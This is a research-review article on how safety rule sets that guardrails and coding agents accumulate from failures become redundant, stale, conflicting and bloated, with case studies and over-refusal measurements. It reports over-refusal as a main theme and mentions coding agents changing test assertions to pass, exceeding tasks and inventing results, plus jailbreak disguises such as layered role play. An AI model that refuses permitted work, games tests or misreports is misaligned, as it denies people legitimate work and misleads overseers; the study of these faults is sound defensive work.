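# How automatically accumulated safety rule sets for language models decay, conflict and bloat

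## What a safety rule set is and how it can go wrong

A guardrail is a component that checks a language model's inputs, outputs or actions while the model runs, and can block them. Developers put guardrails around chatbots and, increasingly, around agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them run commands, edit files or send messages. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes input guardrails, which look for malicious prompts or harmful content, from output guardrails, which check responses and tool calls. Either kind can flag a harmless case (a false positive) or miss a harmful one (a false negative). Over-refusal occurs when false positives stop legitimate requests or work.

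Some guardrails are trained classifiers, but many others depend on safety rules. A safety rule pairs a condition with a verdict, such as refuse or allow, and a system's rule set is all the rules it holds at one time. Until recently, people wrote nearly all of these rules. Several research groups have now built guardrails that write a new rule whenever the system fails, and keep it. After a few hundred failures, such a system has a few hundred rules that nobody planned as a whole, and the set may no longer do what each rule was added to do.

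### Code, logic and plain language

The simplest rules are text patterns in code. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) describes a guardrail with 174 rules, each a regular expression that a program compares with the action an agent proposes. A match returns allow, warn, block or review. Other systems generate the code. For example, GuardAgent, mentioned in *guardscope* (2026), a study of runtime controls, turns a safety request into a program that checks an agent's actions.

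Rules in logic combine yes-or-no tests. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSpec*, give this one, where *e* is a single event in an agent's session:

*r(e) = destructive file operation(e) AND NOT temporary file(e)*

The rule fires, meaning its condition is true, when the agent tries to destroy a file that is not temporary. The second half is an exception, a condition that stops the rule from applying in some cases.

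Plain-language rules are written as sentences. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Hu and Hooi, 2026) stores each rule as a label followed by a sentence that begins "If the request uses", names a trick and specifies a refusal. Rules can also permit behavior. One in *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) has the verdict "allow" and reads "Sharing general or public information is appropriate even by professionals in confidential roles". A plain-language rule can express conditions that no text pattern captures, but a language model has to decide each time whether the condition holds. Unlike a regular expression, the same rule can therefore give different results on two readings.

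### How the rules accumulate

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026), a system for handling incidents caused by agents, shows the whole loop in one example. After a tool call, the agent checks whether a sensitive file has ended up in an unprotected directory. If so, the agent deletes the copy and ends the task. AIR then collects the plan, the tool call and the state of the environment, and has the model write a rule that blocks any plan that "suggests copying files from system directories into user-level folders". This is a synthesized rule, meaning one that a program or model derives from failures or examples. AIR stores the rule and consults it when a later plan involves the same tool.

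The steps are failure, report, rule synthesis, storage and retrieval, and other systems implement them differently. In AIR, the report comes from the agent's own check. In Hu and Hooi's defence, it comes from a language model that grades the answer for harm, and in LiSA, it comes from users who complain.

AIR's new rule is broader than the incident that prompted it. The incident involved a *sensitive* file, but the rule covers any file in a system directory, so it would also apply to a developer who wants a copy of a default configuration file. Some broadening is intended, since a rule that matched only the original file would prevent only an exact repeat. But a single failure gives the model little evidence about how broad the rule should be.

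The reporting step can also bias the rule set toward refusal. In Hu and Hooi's loop, only a harmful answer leads to a new rule. A needless refusal scores as safe, so the rule that caused it stays in memory uncorrected. Kim and colleagues let users report wrongful refusals as well as wrongful permissions.

The information stored with a rule matters when someone wants to change it. In *SHE* (2026), a framework that learns safety rules from agents' sessions, a stored rule has fields for its priority, harmless cases it should exempt, and the identifiers of the sessions that support it. The last field is the rule's provenance, a record of the event or evidence that produced it. Without it, a maintainer can see that a rule blocks something harmless but can't tell what removing the rule would let through.

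### The older record: expert systems

The vocabulary for faults in rule sets comes mostly from expert systems, programs of the 1970s to 1990s that imitated a specialist's judgement by applying if-then rules to the facts of a case. When a rule's conditions hold, the rule fires and adds its conclusion, which may in turn satisfy the conditions of other rules. Expert systems are a useful precedent because some stayed in service for years while people kept adding rules, and because researchers built tools to look for the resulting faults, starting with a checker for the medical system ONCOCIN. No guardrail with synthesized rules has a comparable history yet. However, the two kinds of system differ in ways that weaken the comparison. Expert-system rules had formal conditions that a program could compare symbol by symbol, which plain-language rules lack. People wrote the expert-system rules, usually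 slowly and with a specialist at hand. Guardrails also have some users who try to trick them, which medical programs did not.

### Five rules for a file agent

Suppose an agent manages files, and its guardrail has collected these rules, in this order:

1. Refuse all deletions.
2. Refuse deletions in the home folder.
3. Allow deletion of temporary files.
4. Refuse any request to remove a file.
5. Refuse calls to the tool *quick_erase*. (The developers have since withdrawn this tool.)

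A rule is redundant if removing it changes none of the set's verdicts. *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems* (Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh, 1992) defines the term in nearly the same way for expert systems, as a rule whose removal leaves the final conclusions unchanged for every permissible input. Rule 4 restates rule 1, so either could be removed, but not both. Rule 2 is redundant by subsumption, meaning that the broader rule 1 covers everything rule 2 covers and gives the same verdict.

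Redundant rules make a rule set harder to repair. If a maintainer decides that rule 1 is too strict and removes it, nothing changes, because rule 4 still blocks every deletion.

It is also risky to assume that the narrower rule should be deleted. Preece and colleagues treat redundancy as a symptom of a probable error, and one cause they give is a condition missing from the wider rule. Perhaps rule 1 should have read "refuse all deletions that the user did not ask for". In that case rule 2 was right, and a program that keeps the more general rule deletes the correct one. To avoid this, *AgentGuard* (Dai and Wang, 2026), which learns rules from coding agents' mistakes, lets a general rule absorb a specific one only if the general rule restricts no additional legitimate behaviour, a stricter test that rule 1 would fail.

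Rules 1 and 3 conflict, meaning that they apply to the same case, any temporary file, and give incompatible verdicts. *Conflict analysis for management policies*, by Lupu and Sloman, describes the same pattern in computer network administration, where one policy permits an activity and another forbids it. *Modality Conflicts*, a set of lecture notes from Imperial College, explains that detecting an overlap of subject, target and action is enough to find such pairs, so the search need not involve understanding the policies. This works when each policy has separate fields for the three. When rules are written in plain language, a person or program must first work out that "remove a file" and "deletion" are the same action.

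Which verdict wins depends on a priority order, and the order decides more than the conflict itself:

- If refusal always wins, as in Hu and Hooi's defence, rule 3 never affects a verdict. It is unreachable in practice, although its condition is often true.
- If the narrowest rule wins, rule 3 beats rule 1 and the agent may delete temporary files. A temporary file *inside the home folder* falls under rules 2 and 3, neither of which is narrower than the other, so this order gives no answer. Rule 2 has also stopped being redundant, because without it rule 3 would decide the case.
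- If the newest rule wins, rule 4 overrides rule 3 and the refusal returns. Deleting the "duplicate" would now change the verdict on every temporary file.

Whether a rule is redundant can depend on the priority order as well as on the other rules. Preece and colleagues warn of a similar problem in expert systems, some of which deliberately paired a specific rule, tried first, with a general rule that subsumed it and served as the default. This arrangement could break under a program that tried rules in another order. Agents can also have ordering faults. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a study of the software that connects a model to its tools, lists among them an old "always allow" that overrides a newer deny rule. It requires deny rules to come before every other check, and reports that its own software does not yet meet this requirement.

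Rule 5 is unreachable in the stricter sense, since no call can name a tool that does not exist. It is also stale, meaning that the system around it has changed but the rule has not been updated. A stale rule can still fire. If the developers turn the home folder into the agent's scratch space, rule 2 will keep firing but will be wrong nearly every time. Ma and colleagues expect stale rules to be normal for agents, because developers keep updating models, adding tools and revising prompts, and each change can alter which behaviour is safe.

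A gap is a harmful case that no rule covers. For example, none of the five rules applies to an agent that overwrites a document with an empty file. In an expert system, a user would notice a gap because the program reached no conclusion. A guardrail usually lets through anything that no rule blocks, so a gap goes unnoticed until something goes wrong. Yang's measurements show that rules can cover familiar cases much better than new ones. The 174 patterns missed about 6% of the actions they should have blocked in each of two test collections. Developers had used one collection to tune the rules and the other to find missing rules, which they then added. In a third collection, which covered cloud systems and other areas the rules did not target, the patterns missed 46 of the 87 actions they should have blocked.

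A rule or rule set decays when its verdicts get worse over time because its surroundings changed or its edits accumulated. Bloat is growth that adds more delay, errors or upkeep than the extra coverage justifies. The two can occur separately, since a set can decay without gaining rules and bloat while every rule in it is correct. Yang reports a possible example of bloat, in which a pack of extra rules for cloud systems cut the pattern layer's own misses by 20%. When the layer worked beside three language models that judged the same actions, however, the pack caught nothing that the combination would otherwise have missed.

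The usual remedy for these faults is consolidation, which means merging, narrowing or deleting rules to make the set smaller or more consistent. Kim and colleagues argue that a system that only adds rules will accumulate overlapping ones and come to depend on the order in which reports arrived. The five rules show both problems on a small scale.

### Sets that can only refuse

Take rule 3 away and the conflict disappears, whatever the priority order. This holds for any set in which every rule has the same verdict. Such a set refuses a request if at least one rule fires:

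*refuse = r₁ OR r₂ OR … OR rₙ*

If every rule in a set can only refuse requests, the rules can't contradict each other, because a contradiction needs two incompatible verdicts on the same request. A rule that doesn't fire has no effect, so it doesn't count as a verdict to allow. Adding a rule can turn an allowed request into a refused one, but not the reverse. New rules therefore can't create new misses, and the only wrong verdicts they can add are over-refusals. A checker that looks only for contradictions would pass such a set even if it refused every request.

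Rules can conflict when a set includes an allow rule, as above, or an exception meant as a permission. If a maintainer adds "except temporary files" to rule 1, rule 4 still blocks them, so the exception has no effect. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026), IBM software for comparing AI policies, separates permission conflicts from cases where two policies prescribe different responses to the same topic, such as an informative answer in one and an explicit refusal in the other. An instruction from outside the set can also conflict with its rules. AIR's remedy for the exposed file was to delete the copy, which rule 1 did not allow the agent to do.

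### The arithmetic of many small errors

Even good rules misfire occasionally. Let each of *n* refuse rules wrongly fire on a share *p* of harmless requests, and suppose for now that the misfires are independent. A harmless request gets through only if every rule stays silent, which has probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The share of harmless requests that the set flags is therefore

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If each rule wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests (*p* = 0.1%), a hundred rules together flag about 9.5% of them and a thousand flag about 63%. To keep the total at 5% with a thousand rules, each rule could misfire on only about one harmless request in 19,500. *Per-Attack Blocking Hides Catalog Vulnerability* (Karunanithi, 2026) applies the same formula to a different error, permissions that let an agent's tools leak data. It derives the general relation that, for a fixed total, the tolerable error rate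 per decision is roughly inversely proportional to the number of decisions.

Longer sessions are more likely to be flagged by mistake, because under Ma and colleagues' definition one rule firing on one event marks the whole session as unsafe. A hundred rules checked against twenty harmless actions have 2,000 chances to misfire. With the same *p*, and assuming independence, about 86% of such sessions would be flagged.

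Real rules are not independent, and the answer depends heavily on how much their mistakes overlap:

| Rules, each wrong on 0.1% of harmless requests | All misfire on the same requests | Independent | No two misfire on the same request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 63% | 100% |

Rules 1 and 4 of the file agent belong in the first column, since they misfire together. Synthesized rules are likely to overlap a good deal, because one model often writes all of them from similar failures. Karunanithi had fifteen models write permissions for the same tools and found that a model that was too generous with one tool tended to be too generous with others. At an error rate of 8%, sixty such decisions carried about the same total risk as five independent ones. The figure of five comes from permissions and should not be applied to refuse rules,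 but errors in refuse rules plausibly also cluster by the model that wrote them.

*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) states that if errors are "associated", a strong form of positive dependence, their overlap never raises the chance of at least one error above what it would be if they were independent. In its example, two errors with a 5% chance each give a total of 8.3%, compared with 9.75% under independence. Positive correlation between every pair of errors is not enough to guarantee this, and the paper constructs a counterexample.

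Overlapping rules flag fewer harmless requests than separate ones would, but they can make each false positive harder to fix. A harmless request may trigger several rules at once, and the maintainer then has to find and narrow all of them.

The formula also assumes that each rule works separately. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested seven complete safeguards on 100 harmless prompts, first one at a time and then together. When the safeguards ran alone, at least one of them led to a refusal on 60% of the prompts. That figure would have been 81% if their refusals were independent and 39% if they overlapped completely, so they partly overlapped. When all seven ran together, however, they refused 83%, including 23 prompts that none of them had refused alone. Two of the safeguards changed the prompt or the model's instructions, which changed what the others judged. Plain-language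 rules that share one prompt might interact in a similar way, and a guard model may apply each rule less accurately when the list is long.

A system can limit the exposure by consulting fewer rules. AIR checks only those tied to the tool in use, and Hu and Hooi's defence retrieves at most two per request, however many it has stored. The *n* in the formula is then the number of rules retrieved. This makes the retrieval step important, because a correct rule has no effect if the system doesn't retrieve it.

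## A jailbreak defence that writes a rule after each failure

A jailbreak is a prompt that disguises a harmful request so that a language model will answer it. Hu and Hooi built a defence that starts with no rules and writes one whenever a jailbreak succeeds. The model's weights never change, so any gain or damage over time must come from the rules. In their tests, successful attacks became rare but needless refusals became more common, although Hu and Hooi state in their abstract that needless refusals did not increase.

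### From a harmful answer to a stored rule

Each rule describes how an attack disguised its request and leaves out the topic. In one example, an attack used layers of role play to get advice on hacking, and the system stored a rule against layered role play. The rule later blocked a similar prompt about firearms.

The system handles each request as follows:

1. A classifier, which is a single call to a language model, labels the request. The label is "benign", the name of a disguise already in memory, or "other".
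2. The system retrieves at most two rules. It looks first for rules with the same label. If there are none, a language model picks the most similar rules, and if that also fails, the system compares keywords.
3. Another model call reads the retrieved rules and chooses a hard refusal, a soft refusal or permission to answer. Hard refusal takes priority over soft refusal, and soft refusal over permission. If the system has retrieved no rules, it allows the request.
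4. The model responds under that policy. A hard refusal has a fixed opening sentence and a limit of 80 words.
5. A judge, again a language model, scores the response for harm from 1 to 10. A score of 7 or more counts as a successful attack.
6. After a successful attack, the system writes a new rule or updates an old one. It discards near-duplicates and keeps at most four rules per label.

Every stored rule is an instruction to refuse, so two rules can conflict only over how firm the refusal should be. The system can overrule a bad rule only at the policy call, which can still allow a request that the rule covers, but this does not change the rule.

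Each label can have at most four rules, but nothing limits the number of labels. Whenever a disguise labelled "other" succeeds, the system can add a label with room for four more rules. Hu and Hooi also don't specify what happens when a label is full. The system would stop learning about that kind of attack if it rejected the newest rule, and an old attack might work again if it dropped an old one.

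The system never writes a rule for a request that the classifier labelled "benign", even if the judge then finds the answer harmful. A disguised request that fools the classifier can therefore succeed repeatedly without prompting a new rule. The judge can fail too, since it runs on the same model as the rest of the system, and a weak model may misjudge its own answers.

### Fewer successful attacks, at a price

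Hu and Hooi took harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection of 520, and disguised them with four published attack methods. The memory started empty for each method, and early successful attacks counted against the defence. A separate model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the final results. They also checked ordinary performance on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

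| Model | Attack success without the defence, range over four methods | Attack success with the defence | MMLU score, before and after | GSM8K score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.6–57.0% | 0.4–3.5% | 68.7, 66.8 | 71.8, 70.1 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 20.7–58.0% | 0.2–3.1% | 60.8, 61.7 | 83.8, 83.5 |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 5.1–28.5% | 0.1–0.8% | 95.1, 94.2 | 97.3, 95.0 |

The attack success rate fell quickly and by a large amount on every model. On Gemini, it dropped to near zero after the first batch of 20 prompts. One rule can cover most of the prompts that a single attack method produces, because they share a structure.

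The experiment is therefore a good test of whether the rules work, but it shows little about what happens as they accumulate. The researchers don't report how many rules the memory held at the end. They tried retrieving one rule instead of two and storing two per label instead of four, and attack success barely changed, so the extra rules were probably redundant, at least for these attacks.

The small drop in exam scores, at most 2.3 points, is also weaker evidence than it looks. A mathematics problem doesn't resemble a jailbreak, so the classifier should label it "benign" and no rule should apply. The risk is to harmless requests that look like attacks.

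The defence makes 3.07 times as many model calls as the bare model and takes 1.43 times as long. Hu and Hooi count roughly three calls, one each for the classifier, the policy decision and the response. Their algorithm also runs the judge on every response, which would make four. Retrieval keeps the number of rules per request constant as the memory grows, but the classifier has to read a longer list of labels.

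One ablation, a test that removes part of a system to see what it contributes, is directly relevant to bloat. The researchers removed the retrieval step and gave the model every stored rule at once. Attack success rose substantially on Qwen and Llama, tested with one attack method. The researchers' explanation is that without a clear signal about which rule applies, the model often fails to refuse.

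Adding a refusal rule can therefore cause new misses when one model reads all the rules together, which doesn't happen when a program checks each rule separately. But the ablation compares only two settings and doesn't show how many rules it takes to cause these misses.

### Learning only from missed attacks

The paper's appendix contains the most important test for a growing rule set. Hu and Hooi ran Qwen on the safe half of XSTest, a collection of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as questions about how to "kill" a computer process. The system refused 3.6% of them with an empty memory and 9.6% after learning from all four attack methods.

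The researchers attribute the increase to the classifier, which mistook some harmless prompts for attacks, and deny that accumulation is to blame. The two causes are hard to separate, because the classifier's mistakes would do no harm if the memory held no rules to trigger, and each new label gives the classifier another way to be wrong. The prompt for the final response may also contribute. According to the appendix, it includes "the current rule memory" as well as the retrieved rules. If that means the whole memory, stored rules could affect even requests labelled "benign".

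Two measurements aren't enough to tell whether refusals would keep rising. Refusals might have risen only once, because the system now had rules, or they might rise further with each new attack method. Testing the system after each of the four methods would have helped distinguish these possibilities.

The update rule would not reverse the increase, because a needless refusal counts as safe. The system can edit an existing rule, but only after a harmful answer, when the evidence favours a broader rule. Hu and Hooi acknowledge that they have no explicit mechanism for pruning rules or resolving conflicts, and that it is an open question whether a large memory stays consistent over long use. Pruning matters more here than resolving conflicts, because the priority order already settles disagreements between refusals. A pruning step would need a record of needless refusals to identify which rules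 to cut.

Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Membrane*, tested this kind of one-sided learning more directly. Their guardrail also stores what it learns from attacks, but each entry pairs conditions for blocking a request with conditions for allowing a similar harmless one. They added the system's components one at a time and tested it on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for agents, both with matching harmless cases.

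| Guardrail memory | HarmBench: attacks missed | HarmBench: harmless requests refused | AgentHarm: attacks missed | AgentHarm: harmless tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.8% | 4.3% | 36.2% | 14.3% |
| Blocking conditions only | 15.5% | 13.7% | 18.7% | 27.3% |
| Blocking and allowing conditions, learned from pairs | 13.2% | 3.7% | 22.3% | 13.2% |

Blocking conditions alone roughly tripled needless refusals on HarmBench and doubled them on AgentHarm. Learning from pairs removed the increase on both benchmarks, though the defence then missed a few more attacks on AgentHarm. This is good evidence that much of the over-refusal comes from what the memory learns from, rather than from having a memory at all.

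Even with pairs, needless refusals rose in 11 of 12 streams when Choi and colleagues let the memory keep learning from unfamiliar attacks. The largest increase, in percentage points, was from 5.1% to 17.0%, in a stream where missed attacks fell from 73.9% to 34.5%. The researchers argue that the guardrail had started out too permissive and was moving towards a better balance. The final rates are close to those of a fully prepared memory, but the streams are too short to show whether they would settle there. The researchers also supplied a harmless counterpart for every attack, which live traffic doesn't provide.

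*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes another one-sided loop. The system checks both prompts and responses, and stores any attack that the prompt check missed but the response check caught. If the prompt check blocks a harmless prompt, there is no response, so the response check can't correct the mistake. The system wrongly flagged only 1.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts, but the researchers measured this with an already filled memory, not as the memory grew.

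A system needs reports of both kinds of error to escape this pattern. Kim and colleagues also periodically rebuild the memory from all accumulated reports. Rule sets can also face the opposite pressure. In Sigma, a public collection of security detection rules, people have added exclusions over nine years.

### Three rounds of AIR

If one rule can cover many attacks, a rule set might stop growing once it covers the common ones. Xiao and colleagues report something like this for AIR, which writes rules after incidents caused by agents. They sampled 100 tasks for an agent that runs code, 100 for an agent in a simulated home and 50 for an agent that uses a web browser. Each agent did its tasks three times. AIR had no blocking rules in the first round, and could add or refine them after any incident.

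| Agent | Incidents in rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Rules at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 54, 6, 0 | 9 |
| Simulated home | 67, 5, 2 | 11 |
| Browser | 8, 1, 0 | 6 |

The number of rules didn't change in the third round. Nine rules stopped 54 incidents, so AIR was generalising rather than storing one rule per failure.

But three rounds can't establish long-run stability, because the agents repeated the same tasks. AIR writes a rule only after an incident, so the number of rules must stop growing once they block every incident in a fixed set of tasks. A more informative test would give the agents new tasks in each round and change their tools along the way.

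The rule count can also stay the same while each rule becomes broader. The home agent still had two incidents in the third round, and AIR could have responded by rewriting a rule instead of adding one.

Xiao and colleagues give a reason to expect further growth. They found that one of their incident-detection rules usually covers a group of similar tasks, but a different kind of risk usually needs another rule. If the same holds for blocking rules, the size of the set will depend on how many kinds of incident the agent meets. That number could level off for an agent with a narrow job, but there is less reason to expect this for one that keeps getting new tools.

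There is little evidence on over-refusal either. AIR raised no false alarms on 50 safe household tasks and 35 safe browser tasks, but these tests covered the handwritten rules that detect incidents after an action, not the accumulated rules that block plans beforehand. Even for the handwritten rules, zero false alarms in 50 tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. The lack of incidents in the third round doesn't rule out over-refusal, because an agent that refused every plan would also have had none.

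Checking only the rules for the tool in use may not help AIR much when an agent has few tools. The code agent does nearly all its work through one tool that runs Python, so most of its rules probably apply at every step.

### Attacks that match no stored rule

Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) object in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* that a truly new attack matches none of a system's accumulated rules. They are criticising earlier systems that refine rules or prompts, but the objection partly applies to Hu and Hooi's defence. That defence can learn about a new disguise through its "other" label, but only after the model has given at least one harmful answer, and only if the classifier flagged something odd about the request and the judge identifies the harm. Hu and Hooi claim that the defence withstands attacks designed to avoid triggering its rules, but they give no results for that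 test.

How much this matters depends on how quickly attacks change. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) studied ten months of dated prompts from 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of attacks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it every week on its own labels cut the overall miss rate from 4% to 0.3%, with a false positive rate of 0.1%. This worked because most attacks changed gradually, and the researchers warn that it fails against completely new ones. Their data also leave out attackers who adapt to the detector, so the gradual change they found may be a best case.

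Ming and colleagues retrain the guardrail instead of adding rules. Their system runs at the security company Sangfor, where it monitors live traffic for threats that the current guardrail misses. After staff confirm a threat, language models generate about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. The system checks these examples and keeps the ones that are difficult for the guardrail, plus some easy ones. It then trains a new version from the base model on all the examples it has kept so far.

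An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the company's manual process. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. Staff took over the other one, an attack in a language with little training data, after the system failed twice.

This approach can reduce both false positives and missed harmful requests. In one test, the original guardrail wrongly flagged 67% of harmless role-play requests, and retraining cut that to 1.7%. For requests that promote gambling, the guardrail caught only 43% of harmful cases. Retraining raised that to 99% and lowered false positives from 17.8% to 1.5%.

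Retraining alone doesn't explain these results. When Choi and colleagues fine-tuned a guard model on the same paired examples that their memory used, it refused 27% or 53% of XSTest's harmless prompts, depending on the training mix, compared with 9% for the version with the memory. They had only a small set of examples, whereas Ming and colleagues started with about 200,000 records and generated harmless cases close to the boundary. Ming and colleagues also release a new version only if its F1 score on every earlier threat has fallen by no more than five points. A rule-writing system could run the same check before storing a rule, but none of those described here does.

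Retraining also moves the accumulation into the training data. The six threats that Ming and colleagues describe in detail added roughly 12,000 to 17,000 examples, and later versions will carry them too. If an example goes out of date, it may be hard to tell which refusals it causes. A maintainer can read and delete a bad rule in Hu and Hooi's memory, but undoing a bad training round means going back to the previous model.

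## Rules that coding agents accumulate from their mistakes

Coding agents edit, run and test software. Many read an instruction file, usually AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, at the start of every session, and developers often add a line to it after the agent makes a mistake. These files are useful evidence of how rules accumulate because version control preserves every edit. Unlike guardrails, though, the rules are only advice that an agent can ignore, and most of them concern code quality rather than harm.

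### A file designed to grow

*Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty, 2026) describes a file of rules for coding agents at Microsoft, which worked on a platform of more than 35 services. When a developer accepts a review comment on an agent's code and thinks the mistake could recur elsewhere, they write a rule against it. Under the first design principle, the team adds and refines rules but doesn't remove them.

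The file started with 5 behavioural rules. It had 10 after one week, 16 after two and 18 after three, and stayed at 18 in the fourth. The stored instructions totalled 4,809 words; 3,181 were shared and 1,628 belonged to a single developer. The researchers think growth slowed because the rules already covered the most common mistakes. That is plausible, but the fourth week had only two working sessions, too few to show that growth had stopped.

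The abstract states that all the rules came from review feedback. But according to the paper's breakdown, human reviewers supplied only 7 of the 18. Automated review tools supplied 4, failures in production led to 3, and the researchers label the other 4 "self-discovered". The researchers argue that the file is safer than one an agent writes for itself because every rule comes from a human review comment, and this breakdown weakens that argument.

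The main result is that none of nine kinds of mistake recurred after the team had written a rule against it, in 74 "session-exposures". If the exposures were independent and each had a 4% chance of a recurrence, the chance of seeing none would be

*(1 − 0.04)⁷⁴ ≈ 5%*

Zero in 74 is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

The exposures were not independent, though. The researchers recorded 11 sessions and counted every session after a rule's introduction as an exposure for that rule, so one session could count as nine exposures. They also counted sessions in which the mistake may have been impossible, since only four of the 11 were for generating code and others were for reviewing it or investigating incidents. If the ten sessions after the first are the independent units, seeing no recurrences is consistent with a recurrence rate of up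 to 26% per session.

The study also had no control group, so it is unclear how often the agent would have repeated these mistakes without the rules. It did not measure whether any rule made the agent avoid something harmless.

### The HttpClient conflict

The team found one conflict among its rules, and it concerned .NET, Microsoft's software framework. A .NET type marked *IDisposable* holds a resource, such as an open file, that the program should release after use. Rule 1 required a *using* declaration, which releases the resource automatically, for every *IDisposable* type.

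One of these types is *HttpClient*, which sends web requests. But when a program gets its clients from a factory that manages their lifetimes, it shouldn't dispose of them itself. A reviewer caught the agent doing this, and the team added Rule 8 to forbid it. The agent then had one rule that required it to dispose of clients from a factory and another that prohibited it.

Rule 1 may have caused the mistake that led to Rule 8, since the agent had done exactly what Rule 1 requires. The researchers don't say whether the agent was following the rule at the time. A code review revealed the conflict, and the team resolved it by narrowing the scope of Rule 1.

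The automated check that runs at the start of each session could not have found this conflict. It only verifies that the instruction file has all its sections, that other files have the required fields, and that documents are dated. Both rules were well formed. To detect the contradiction, a checker would have to know that *HttpClient* is an *IDisposable* type, which neither rule mentions. A program that could get this information from a compiler and interpret both rules might find the overlap. The researchers present the format check as a reason why the file "can grow safely", but the check doesn't justify that claim. They do list automated conflict detection as future work.

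Somebody noticed one conflict among the 18 rules, but there may be more. The team doesn't report checking all 153 pairs of rules, and a set of 500 rules would have 124,750 pairs.

### AgentGuard: 461 findings and 15 guardrails

Dai and Wang took the opposite approach in AgentGuard and merged nearly everything before the agent saw any of it. They started from 461 records of coding agents misbehaving, each of which a person had reviewed. A record yields one finding, which states what the agent did, in what context and with what result. AgentGuard turns each finding into a rule with five fields. One of their examples comes from an agent that "fixed" a bug by changing the test that exposed it:

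- *When:* the task is to fix source code, and a test exposes the bug.
- *DoNot:* change the test's assertion (the result it expects) to get past the failure.
- *Unless:* the task explicitly asks for a correction to the test.
- *Instead:* fix the code and run the test again.
- *ApplyAt:* while modifying the project and while validating it.

The *Unless* field puts the exception inside the rule, so the exception can't conflict with the rule as a separate allow rule might. The *Instead* field gives the agent a way to continue its work.

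AgentGuard then repeats three operations until the set stops changing. It merges two rules as duplicates, keeping the evidence from both, if they prohibit the same action at the same stage under compatible conditions and prescribe the same response. Next, it applies its strict test for subsumption. When a general rule absorbs a specific one, the general rule takes over the specific rule's exceptions. If two rules prescribe different responses to what looks like the same action, AgentGuard keeps them apart or refines their conditions. Finally, it discards rules that lack evidence, that an agent couldn't apply before acting, that offer no clear alternative, or that interfere with legitimate work.

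This left 15 guardrails, about one for every 31 findings. AgentGuard sorts them under five routing entries, such as "project changes" and "command execution and recovery". Before using a tool, the agent picks the entry that fits its current work and loads only the relevant guardrails. Despite their name, the guardrails are instructions in the prompt and can't stop an action.

Dai and Wang tested the result on 100 tasks that were not used to write the rules. Each task contained one trap, such as an unsafe request or a missing file, among otherwise legitimate steps. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did every task three times with AgentGuard and three times without, for 600 runs in total.

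| Share of 300 runs in which the agent ... | Without AgentGuard | With AgentGuard |
|---|---|---|
| did something abnormal, such as exceeding the task or inventing a result | 69.0% | 26.7% |
| handled the trap correctly | 25.0% | 62.7% |
| finished all the legitimate work that remained possible | 49.0% | 42.0% |
| needlessly refused or abandoned legitimate work | 0% | 19.3% |
| completed the whole task successfully | 21.7% | 35.0% |

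AgentGuard greatly reduced abnormal behaviour, mostly without blocking legitimate work. Reviewers judged that it had prevented an abnormal action in 129 runs, and in 100 of these no legitimate work was lost. It added only 2.5% to the cost of each run and 3.9% to the time.

With AgentGuard, over-refusal rose from 0 to 58 of 300 runs, and the share of legitimate work finished fell from 49% to 42%. Dai and Wang conclude that AgentGuard preserves benign behaviour because this drop is not statistically significant. But the confidence interval runs from a loss of 17 percentage points to a gain of 3, so a serious loss is quite possible. They trace the problem to agents that stop after a guardrail applies when they could have continued with the rest of the task.

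Other features of the test make the results uncertain. The reviewers could tell which runs had used AgentGuard because its instructions appeared in the record. Every task contained a trap, so the over-refusal rate on ordinary work is unknown. All the runs used the same software project. Dai and Wang compared the 15 guardrails with no guardrails, not with the 461 unmerged rules, so the experiment doesn't show how much the merging helped. The set stayed fixed during the test, so the results don't show how it behaves as new findings arrive.

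### Two opposite uses of "subsume"

Both papers use the word "subsume" in their policies for overlapping rules, but in opposite senses. In the Microsoft file, "the more specific rule subsumes the general one", while in AgentGuard the general rule absorbs the specific one, which is also how the checkers for expert systems used the term.

Suppose a file contains these two rules:

- *Wide:* Do not edit test files.
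- *Narrow:* Do not change an assertion to make a failing test pass.

The Microsoft policy risks missed failures. With only the narrow rule, the agent may delete the failing test or mark it to be skipped, which the wide rule would have prevented. Always keeping only the wide rule risks over-refusal, because the agent then can't write a test for a new feature or correct a faulty test when the user asks.

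AgentGuard's condition avoids the second mistake because it doesn't allow the wide rule to absorb the narrow one when the wide rule restricts legitimate work that the narrow one permits. But if both rules stay in the set, the wide rule still forbids new tests, and only the later check for interference with legitimate work could remove it. It would be better to rewrite the wide rule as "Do not delete, skip or weaken a test unless the task asks for it", which would make the narrow rule redundant without blocking new tests.

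The *HttpClient* rules show that neither policy works for a conflict. Keeping only Rule 8 would have removed the agent's instruction to release files and database connections, while keeping only Rule 1 would have brought back the original mistake. The team kept both and narrowed Rule 1, which went against its stated policy for overlaps but matched AgentGuard's treatment of conflicts.

### Why old instructions stay

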